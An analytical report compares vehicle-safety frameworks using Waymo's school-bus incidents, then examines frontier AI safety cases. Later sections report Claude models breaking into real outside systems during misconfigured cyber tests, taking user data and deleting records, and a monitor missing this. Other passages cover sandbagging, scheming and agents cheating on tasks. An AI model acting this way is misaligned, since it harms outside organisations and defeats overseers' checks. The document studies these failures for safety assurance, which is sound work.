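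The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that none of the incidents involved a collision. If the 24 violations in Austin were independent and typical, that record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate of nearly 12 collisions per 100 violations.

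Peña was also confident that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That could be true, but testing it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars have encountered. If they encountered 2,000 in Austin while the district recorded its 19 incidents, they illegally passed about one in 100, but if they encountered 50,000, they passed about one in 2,600. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle.

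### Where the hazard should have come up

This section analyzes how the frameworks would apply to this case and makes no finding about what Waymo did. The investigations are still open, and the public record does not show which hazards Waymo's engineers considered or which standards they followed. The UN regulation could not have applied, because it is not in force and the United States is not a party to the treaty behind it.

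ISO 21448 covers this defect because it can occur without any part of the car breaking. Under Clause 6, engineers would list "moves off while the bus's signals are on" as a hazardous behaviour. It would stay on the list because it could kill a child, and a child can't be relied on to get out of the way. Exposure is not a factor under Clause 6, so the engineers could not drop the behaviour on the grounds that robotaxis seldom meet school buses. Under Clause 7, they would look for conditions that could trigger the behaviour, such as a prediction that the bus is about to leave.

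The hazard was easy to foresee, but its trigger was harder to predict and belonged in ISO 21448's area 3, unknown and hazardous, until the cars began driving past buses. After the August release, the engineers should have returned to Clause 5 to check what the new predictions affected. They would also have needed a test that continued after the car stopped, because every car with this defect would have passed a trial that ended when it came to a halt.

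SACE's decision analysis leads to the trigger more directly. Suppose the analysts consider two facts, whether the bus's signals are on and whether the car is blocking the bus. Each can be true or false in reality and in the car's internal model, and the car can stay or go, which gives 32 combinations. In one of them, the signals are on and the car has recognised them, but its model wrongly records that it is blocking the bus, and it sets off. Better detection of the signals would not help in this case. The analysts would need a rule that staying stopped takes priority over clearing the way, and Waymo's fix introduced such a rule. They would have reached that rule only if they had thought to include whether the car was blocking the bus.

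UL 4600 doesn't provide a method for finding the hazard, but its prompts could have led a team to ask how the car responds to vehicles with special rights. The standard's broad definition of the "item" would be more useful for the January incident, because if the item includes the remote assistance service, the safety case has to cover what happens when an assistant is wrong. SACE's guideword "erroneous but credible" leads to the same question. One remedy would be to keep the car stationary if its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

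The UN rules require the vehicle to comply with traffic rules, and Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped for a school bus with its signals on. A manufacturer working through the traffic code would have found the hazard without having to imagine it, but would not have learned from the code that a new prediction method could cause it.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called predictability, which none of these frameworks contains. It is how well other road users can anticipate a vehicle's behaviour before they have to commit to their own. A child who sees a car stop will probably take it as safe to cross. A car that stops and then starts again may be more dangerous than one that never slowed down, because the child might have waited for the moving car to pass.

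### What developers would have had to show about learned parts

The recall report does not specify whether the changed prediction method is a learned component. If it is, AMLAS would call for a measurable safety requirement, such as a limit on how often the component predicts that a bus will leave while the stop arm is out. The training data would have to cover buses at each stage of loading. As with the pedestrians in yellow clothing, an overall accuracy score could hide a failure around school buses.

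Accurate predictions would not be enough either. When the last child is climbing aboard, a prediction that the bus will leave soon is correct but does not justify driving past. The danger comes from the rule that uses the prediction, and AMLAS covers that rule only if somebody has already written it into the component's requirements, a task that falls under SACE.

The other documents call for less detail. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers would trace the requirement for school buses to matching data, and under UL 4600 they would support their claims about perception and data. ISO 21448 and the UN rules would add little. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses, and requested video showing the predicted paths of nearby road users. A developer that had followed AMLAS would already have much of this material, but the agency asked for it only after the incidents.

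### Whether a good average excuses the failure

A company using ISO 21448 could choose a positive risk balance as its acceptance criterion, and a fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers might meet it easily. But the standard also requires that no known scenario create an unreasonable risk for specific road users, such as children at a school bus. Under UL 4600, a developer could rely on the fleet's average risk unless the safety case included separate limits of the kind Koopman proposes. AMLAS and SACE take their definition of "safe enough" from elsewhere.

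Under the UN rules, the average could not excuse a breach of traffic law. The benchmark of a competent and careful driver would not help the manufacturer either, because such a driver would have waited. A comparison with ordinary traffic on that street might instead make the robotaxi look normal, because five people drove past the bus on 12 January.

A fixed rule can also cause problems. A car that never moves once it has stopped can block an ambulance, which is why Waymo's features for keeping its cars out of the way are useful. In July 2026, NHTSA's chief, Jonathan Morrison, told driverless car companies to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Somebody has to decide which duty comes first in each situation, and the law already gives priority to stopping when a school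 bus has its stop arm out.

The cars' average safety matters for some decisions, but it could not justify leaving the defect in place, because Waymo could remove it without giving up any of the safety its cars provide. The company began installing the fix six days after deciding to do so. The ALARP principle, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, would lead to the same conclusion. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

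The Austin district's request that Waymo stop operating at the times when students are usually picked up and dropped off was a harder case. If people then made the same journeys in cars with human drivers, crashes could increase overall, and the fleet's record would be a legitimate argument against a pause. The argument would be stronger if Waymo could show a low rate of violations per bus, since the children bear this risk and most of the benefit goes to other people.

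### What a repeat after the fix would trigger

A UL 4600 safety case might claim that Waymo's cars stay stopped until the bus's signals turn off. Its safety performance indicator would count the times they did not. With a threshold of zero, the incident on 22 September would have proved the claim false that day, and the company would have had to investigate. Waymo's monitoring did find that incident, but its engineers identified the defect only in October, when they analysed a rise in such incidents. Waymo decided to send out a fix 38 days after the first incident.

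The incidents after 17 November would also disprove the claim that the update had solved the problem. The company would have to look for another cause and, if necessary, restrict its cars until it found one. A pause during school runs, which the district asked for in November and again in January, is the kind of restriction UL 4600 provides for.

Under Clause 13 of ISO 21448, the manufacturer would also have to compare the actual risk with its estimate, but without a threshold set in advance, there is more room to argue over when to act. Under AMLAS, engineers would return to an earlier stage if a learned component had failed, but retraining the predictor would not prevent another wrong answer from a remote assistant. SACE has no process for incidents after release.

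The UN rules would require the manufacturer to investigate and update its list of hazards, but the authority might learn of the incidents only from a periodic report if violations without a crash fell below the threshold for prompt reports. The reporting thresholds that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation has criticised concern injuries and towed vehicles, and these incidents involved neither. NHTSA has not been quick either, since it opened its recall query almost a year after Waymo completed the fix.

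Waymo's statement about citations since March is not strong evidence that the problem is gone, because a camera or police officer has to record a violation before a citation is issued, and schools are closed for much of the summer. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need records of about 3,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that drives two million miles a week could presumably collect those records fairly soon.

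NHTSA is also planning rules on "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. A school bus test would be an obvious candidate, but it would have to run until the bus had retracted its stop arm. Manufacturers would also have to repeat it after each update to find a defect like the one in the August release.

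### The frameworks side by side

| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 | AMLAS | SACE | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Process for reducing hazards that arise without a fault | Requirements for the content of a safety case | Method for assuring a learned component | Method for assuring a whole autonomous system | Conditions for legal approval |
| **Scope** | Road vehicles at every level of automation | Driverless cars, trucks and other mobile machines | Mainly components trained offline on labelled examples | Autonomous systems of any kind, up to release | Vehicles that can perform the whole driving task |
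| **Hazard identification** | Hazardous behaviour, then its triggers, then a search for unknown scenarios | Any reasonable method, plus lists of prompts | Starts from the system's requirements; engineers report new types of failure | Analysis of decisions, of the design and of leaving the operating domain | Foreseeable situations, plus fixed rules on driving |
| **Learned components** | Optional annex | Claims about errors and data, with no pass mark | Six stages, from requirements to deployment | Passes requirements on to AMLAS | Same rules as for other software |
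| **Acceptance criteria** | Developer chooses and justifies | Developer defines in the safety case | Come from the system's requirements | "Sufficiently safe", defined elsewhere | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
| **Independent review** | Review of the evidence before release | Independent assessor, who may be in-house | Separate team verifies the component | Left to the company's wider safety process | Authority assesses the safety case under type approval |
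| **Duties after release** | Monitor the risk and compare it with the estimate | Track safety performance indicators and correct the safety case | Monitor inputs and outputs; repeat the deployment stage after updates | None | Report, investigate and update the list of hazards |

### Disagreements and divisions of labour

Most of the differences in the table reflect complementary roles. AMLAS covers one part of the system, while SACE covers the whole system. Applying ISO 21448 produces evidence for the argument that UL 4600 requires. Shinde and colleagues likewise treat UL 4600 as the standard for the overarching safety case.

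UL 4600 lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, while under the UN regulation an authority can reject the developer's answer. A developer could in principle use a UL 4600 safety case to justify a small rate of illegal passes, but the UN regulation requires compliance with traffic rules. A company that wanted to satisfy both would have to meet the stricter limit.

UL 4600 and ISO 21448 also conflict on timing, because UL 4600 tolerates more uncertainty at release. The school-bus case partly supports both positions. A test that ran until the bus left might have caught the defect before release, but it might not have revealed how a remote assistant could defeat the fix.

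A manufacturer can still use all of these documents in one safety case. For school buses, the main claim would be that the car stays stopped until the bus's signals are off. At least five claims would have to support it:

- The car recognises the bus and its signals. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 cover the evidence, including the training data.
- No other driving rule can override the duty to stay stopped. SACE's decision analysis covers this, and ISO 21448 covers the search for conditions that could trigger a mistake.
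- A wrong answer from a remote assistant cannot send the car past the bus. UL 4600's broad "item" covers this.
- A broken camera or computer does not make the car move off. ISO 26262 covers this.
- The company will find out if any of these claims stops being true. UL 4600's indicators and the UN duties after release cover this.

Under the UN regulation, the authority would then assess whether the whole argument met the standard of a competent and careful driver.

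The August release made the second claim false, and the wrong answer in January made the third false. Waymo's recall report describes a fix for the August problem and mentions other improvements around school buses without specifying them. If those improvements did not address the remote assistants, the fix could have worked as intended and the car would still have passed the bus on 12 January.

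## Safety cases written for frontier AI models

In 2024, researchers began trying to write safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety case for a robotaxi can specify the roads, the weather and the behaviour that would hurt someone. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single task to test and no comparable list of conditions, because the model may write a poem for one user and debug a power company's software for the next.

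*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen arguments that a safety case might use. It grades each on how soon developers could make it, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument gets full marks on all three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for the models of the time. That case rests on an inability argument, which claims that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm even if it tries.

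The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It planned to sketch the arguments first.

### Arguing that a model cannot help attackers

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose inability because it was the simplest argument available and developers already relied on it, often without writing it down.

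The main claim in Goemans and colleagues' safety case is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They give no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they did not think anyone could reliably check a frontier model against one. Someone has to set the limit separately from the safety case, after weighing the model's benefits.

The argument then divides attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, developers write risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. These do the work that a list of hazards does in a car's safety case. One branch of the template runs like this:

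- Risk model: a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
- Claim: the model does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.
- Proxy tasks: two sets of "capture the flag" challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the model has to retrieve a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
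- Evidence: the model, with the tools and help an attacker might give it, scores below the apprentice's level on both sets.

Each step needs its own support. To set the pass mark, developers need to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the challenges using only internet search. They also need evidence that success on the challenges predicts success against real targets. Goemans and colleagues list ways a claim could fail, called "defeaters". For example, a company eager to release its model may choose tasks the model does badly.

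A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Better prompts, extra tools and further training can raise a model's performance, so the template requires evidence that testers used the methods a real attacker would. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training it on examples of successful attacks may bring out a hidden ability, but this can fail if the examples are poor, and a government's hackers may have better examples than the testers do.

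Even if a model fails all 40 challenges in a set, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence, assuming the challenges are independent and typical of real targets. An attacker who tried a model with that success rate on 50 targets would have a 97% chance of getting into at least one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template measures the skill a model adds and that later versions should also cover how many attacks the model makes possible.

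### How sure the developer would have to be

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence the cyber template could give. They took a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%. A full safety case would have many more parts. With 70 independent parts, 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 61% overall.

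The researchers doubt that anyone could be 99.3% sure about matters such as future attacks. A second argument for the same claim would help. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. However, two sets of challenges written by the same team might well share a mistake.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates repeatable, which addresses one complaint about expert judgement, but they can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots.

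Carmakers can use ISO 26262 to decide how much assurance work a given risk calls for. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

### What is left once models can attack

By 2026, frontier models were finding and exploiting flaws in real systems. The claim about the data analyst could still be true if an expert directed the model or the work cost far more than $1,000. But the developer would then be relying on the attacker's lack of money or skill, and that support weakens as models get cheaper to run and agents do more of the steps themselves.

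The inability argument is also hard to replace if it fails. Developers test the easiest risk models first, reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage anything harder. If the model turns a non-expert into a competent attacker, the claim about conventional attacks is false, whatever the other tests show. The developer could still argue that the model gives no real help to a well-resourced state, but that would be harder to support because such a state may have private collections of software flaws that the testers cannot get.

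The template also assumes a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by a model acting on its own to later research, calling such capabilities speculative. A risk model that starts with a malicious user would miss the hazard of an agent breaking into a company's system while carrying out a routine task. In the terms of ISO 21448, that hazard would have been in area 3, which covers unknown hazardous scenarios.

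An inability argument can still work for weaker models, and for dangers where tests show a wide gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires. For a capable model, the tests still help measure what its safeguards have to withstand. Goemans and colleagues name two other kinds of argument, one that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing harm and one that the model can be trusted not to cause it. Both need much more evidence about how the company designed, trained and runs the system than the cyber template provides.

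### Starting from the system in use

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at York, builds on AMLAS and SACE and applies the same whole-system approach to narrow components and general-purpose models. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reviewer can trace one to another. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, including attention to context and matching the effort to the risk.

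A hospital might use a frontier model to summarise patients' notes. The cyber template would establish whether the model could help an attacker. A SACE-style analysis would start on the ward, where a summary that left out an allergy might lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. Engineers could then set a limit on such omissions and test the model against it, much as AMLAS turns a requirement for a car into one for a pedestrian detector. The balanced part of the argument would have to cover whether the summaries were worse for some groups of patients, and who could read them.

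Defining a specific use provides much of what general-purpose models lack, because engineers can then say what counts as an error. It helps less with misuse. For example, a company that sells a model to a hospital also sells it to millions of other people, some of whom may want to attack the hospital. Analyzing how the model is used on a ward would not reveal that threat.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a proposal by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (January 2026), is also intended for users of AI systems. The researchers, most of whom work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give several reasons why older safety cases do not transfer easily to AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no correct answer to compare its output with. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may find that the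 supplier has changed it without notice.

One paper classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case can use, and provides templates for common problems, to make safety cases easier to write and compare. One template covers systems that lack a correct answer to test against. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders. If such a system and a panel of officials disagreed about one bid in ten, nobody could look up who was right. The developer might instead argue that the system adds no risk compared with the officials. This argument is close to GAMAB, the "at least as good" principle in ISO 21448, and has the same weakness, since matching officials whom nobody certified may not mean much.

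Another template, by Lee and colleagues, covers changes to the model. It would link the safety case's claims to live measurements and keep each approved version of the case in a registry, so that an auditor could see what had changed. The measurements resemble UL 4600's safety performance indicators. They would help only if the company learned of a change soon enough to act, which is difficult when a supplier changes the model without notice.

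### What "Clear, Compelling Arguments" finds missing

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper from York by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, objects that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without most of the engineering practice behind it. Its main complaint is that most frontier safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that tests have found nothing too dangerous, whereas engineers in other industries begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the product is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence.

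Goemans and colleagues limited their template to deployment decisions and said that a full safety case covering a model's whole life did not yet seem feasible. They could also reasonably defend this limit for weak models, because how developers build a model matters less if it cannot do serious harm. The developer of a model that can attack real systems cannot use that defence, because the model's safety depends on decisions made during training and afterwards.

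Feakins and colleagues also faulted the cyber template for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The evidence consists of plans to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. Such plans could limit the damage, but they cannot show that there is no risk. A proper argument would have to cover how fast an attack could spread compared with how fast the company could respond, and what happens if the company has published the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Goemans and colleagues had listed slow responses and commercial pressure to keep a model running as defeaters, but had not answered either.

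The York researchers consider the treatment of hazards inconsistent too. Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's learned goal that differs from what its developers intended becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions. In ordinary safety engineering, engineers would list it as a hazard first, then assess how likely and how severe the harm could be. A small failure could then serve as a warning of a larger one.

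The paper's own example is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers what the developers did during development, at deployment and after release.

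The paper works through the weapons hazard in steps. The model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for developers to filter completely. They therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so developers add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The risk owner may also have to accept that training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

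This example covers more of a model's life than the cyber template does, but in much less detail. The evidence in the diagram comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model. The example addresses only two hazards, so it cannot support a claim about catastrophes in general unless the developers have dealt with all the others. Feakins and colleagues present it as a basic illustration, and a developer would have to do most of the work of turning it into a safety case.

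Their answer on acceptable risk is weaker. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite, and suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But ALARP weighs the cost of each further measure against the safety it adds, so if the harm were infinite, no measure that reduced its probability could cost too much. Someone would still have to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

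### The Institute's defence

*Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and can support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks describing what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. A safety case can show whether a particular system meets its developer's company-wide framework.

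*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes how a company would use a safety case. The writer sends it to a red team, which looks for flaws. If the red team approves the case, it goes to a decision-maker, and either of them can send it back. After release, if someone posted a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) on social media, the incident team could check whether the safety case had covered it and whether the existing protections were enough.

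They also describe a safety case that evolves throughout development, which is much of what the York researchers want. They concede that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe. Open questions include how to word the main claim, how to measure confidence in it and how far test results apply outside the test. They argue that researchers should start anyway, because writing sketches and templates will help solve these problems.

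The cyber template supports them on this point. Because its assumptions are written down, Barrett, Fox and colleagues could calculate how much confidence it needed, and Feakins and colleagues could find the missing argument. Both groups would have had less to criticise if a developer had published only test scores.

The defence is weaker when a company treats a sketch as permission to release a model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, expects safety cases to have fairly small effects on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. He also shares Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

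Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues about company culture. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation and its training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think culture matters more as capability grows, because people need to be careful with a model that nobody fully understands. The Tempe crash supports their view, because safety culture mattered there even though Uber's software had far narrower abilities than a frontier model.

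### Whether anyone understands the argument

Outsiders have begun to examine a real frontier safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue their own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the review. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its logic, built a model of the system it described, weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims. This process is close to the technical review that UL 4600 has required since 2022, and it was possible only because DeepMind had published the case.

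AI can now write much of a safety case, which creates a further problem for reviewers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but a coherent document may no longer show that anyone does. The paper proposes that whoever approves a system should also make a short, structured case that their own understanding is good enough. Tests would check whether approvers can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. Approvers would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers showed that such tests could be written, but they have not yet tried them on anyone.

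They applied the method to a fictional company that makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants a frontier coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The company would have to consider whether the agent might deliberately put dangerous code into a product. A safety case for the model itself would help the company argue that the agent would not do this. The company could include that case in its own safety case, as a carmaker can with an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian detector. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently give their customers such safety cases. The robot maker would therefore have to assemble its own evidence about a model that it did not train and that its supplier could change at any time.

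## Frontier agents in real systems: where the frameworks fit and where they fail

A customer like the robot maker would want to know how a frontier agent behaves when its situation differs from its instructions. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from tests that went wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges set on fictional networks. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside company called Irregular, had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet.

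*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. The harm included bulk downloads of user data and deleted records.
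- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test shut the machine down automatically. It went looking for the target, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and broke into outside systems.

The two recurring problems Anthropic identified were biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models coordinated, hid what they had done or pursued goals beyond the exercise. The models were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have. The incidents are still useful for testing the frameworks, because Anthropic replayed the runs with small changes to see what altered the models' behaviour.

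### Recognising the edge of the domain

SACE's seventh stage, which covers systems leaving their operating domain, closely fits these incidents. The intended domain was a sealed network, and the models crossed its edge without treating it as a boundary.

Mythos 5 was able to recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. But during the run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

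But better recognition would not have been enough, just as it would not help the car in SACE's example, which detects a cyclist and pulls out anyway. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning allowed that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop the plan, though the model still looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

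Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that a company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An agent's operating domain therefore has to specify both where the agent works and what it has permission to affect.

SACE also has engineers check whether a system keeps recognising the edge of its operating domain for long enough. In replays of a Mythos 5 run that originally lasted nearly 1,900 actions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

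SACE's decision analysis is harder to apply because it depends on knowing what the system's internal model records. Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the labels that Uber's software had given the pedestrian. The nearest equivalent in an agent is its written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that conclusion because it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When asked about real-world harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers it was told would stay private and 13% of other answers.

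SACE's minimum risk strategy would have helped in at least two of the incidents. For an agent that has lost its target, the safest course is usually to stop and report the problem. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing the research model to end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of discovering the loss. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times in all. Engineers working through Stage 7 would have had to provide a way out, which would have taken very little effort. It wouldn't always have worked, because at a later point in the research model's run, the model ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

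### Scenarios that nobody had listed

Scenario lists like those used for road vehicles are much less useful for frontier agents. Streets vary, but pedestrians, cyclists and animals appear on them again and again, so the UN rules can describe how each may behave. An agent's surroundings include any software it can reach, and its users keep giving it new tasks.

Anthropic already ran many cybersecurity exercises before releasing a model, but it had never run one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within scope. Each feature alone might have looked harmless. The company has since added such tests, which moves this hazard from ISO 21448's area 3 (unknown) to area 2 (known). It expects that other gaps remain.

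Reports from users could help fill them, much as UL 4600's prompts pass on experience from other companies. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, with some reports in more than one category. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post about striking failures more often than dull ones, so the percentages do not show how common each hazard is. A team could still ask whether its own agent might misbehave in each of these ways.

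### Whether recklessness is a functional insufficiency

The missing statement of scope is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448 because it is a gap in the specification. The open connection was an ordinary fault in the test environment, so it doesn't fall into that category.

Recklessness is harder to classify, because a shortfall in performance is usually something a system cannot do, such as detecting a pedestrian in glare. Mythos 5 could recognise real systems, and greater skill made it more dangerous. It spent much of its run trying one way after another to publish the package. Developers want the same persistence when an agent is repairing a program.

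ISO 21448 can cover recklessness if the developers include restraint in the agent's intended function. If they specify only that the agent must find the flag, a reckless run that finds it meets the specification. If they also require the agent to leave outside systems alone and stop when it is unsure, the same run falls short, and testers can measure how often that happens.

The standard's search for triggering conditions would need to change too. Engineers look mainly at the surroundings, such as low sun or fog, but part of the trigger here was the model's own earlier activity. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions acknowledged a possible real-world impact. By action 250, the share had fallen to about 15%. A test for this behaviour therefore has to include hundreds of earlier actions, or a convincing substitute for them, whereas a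 braking test can begin a few seconds before the pedestrian appears.

### When the model is nearly the whole system

AMLAS suited SMIRK because SMIRK's network only had to detect pedestrians. In an agent, one model interprets the request, makes the plan, chooses the tools and decides when to stop, so a requirement such as "affect no outside system" applies to the model almost unchanged. The model's task can also be anything a user asks for.

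Engineers can still turn parts of that requirement into measurements. Anthropic simulated the incidents and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. Over 150 runs, the share was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If a limit were set in advance, this test would resemble AMLAS verification. But SMIRK's team could describe its country road well enough to argue that the test images covered it, and nobody can yet make that argument for an open set of tasks.

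AMLAS's attention to training data would have been useful when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included exercises that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version. Employees found it more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Its alignment scores were slightly lower, but the difference was within normal variation. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

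The two versions also differed in another reward, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the exercises. A later experiment gave better evidence, in which Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such exercises. That copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

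Under AMLAS, developers would have logged the choice between versions and tested both against the safety requirements. This would have helped only if those requirements covered biased reasoning, a problem Anthropic was not tracking closely at the time. The episode supports the argument by Feakins and colleagues that a frontier safety case should cover decisions made during training. It also illustrates AMLAS's rule that data must be relevant to where the system will be used. Many of the training environments were simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this makes its models more likely to conclude they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

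The rest of an agent, including its network connections, permissions and monitors, is easier to assure with conventional methods. These parts need to fail independently of the model. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to look for common-cause failures, in which one problem defeats several protections at once. Anthropic found one when it ran a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% without that reasoning. The company says its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably.

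### Thirty thousand clean runs

None of the frameworks limits how often an agent may misbehave, but a regulator that set a limit could now compare it with public figures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security startup that tests AI models, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same score, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

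Suppose an authority required a cheating rate below 1 in 10,000, shown with 95% confidence. By the zero-event formula used for test driving, an agent would need 3.00 / 0.0001, or about 30,000, runs without cheating. At their measured rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 240 times in that many runs and Fable 5.2 about 1,230 times, so both would fail almost immediately.

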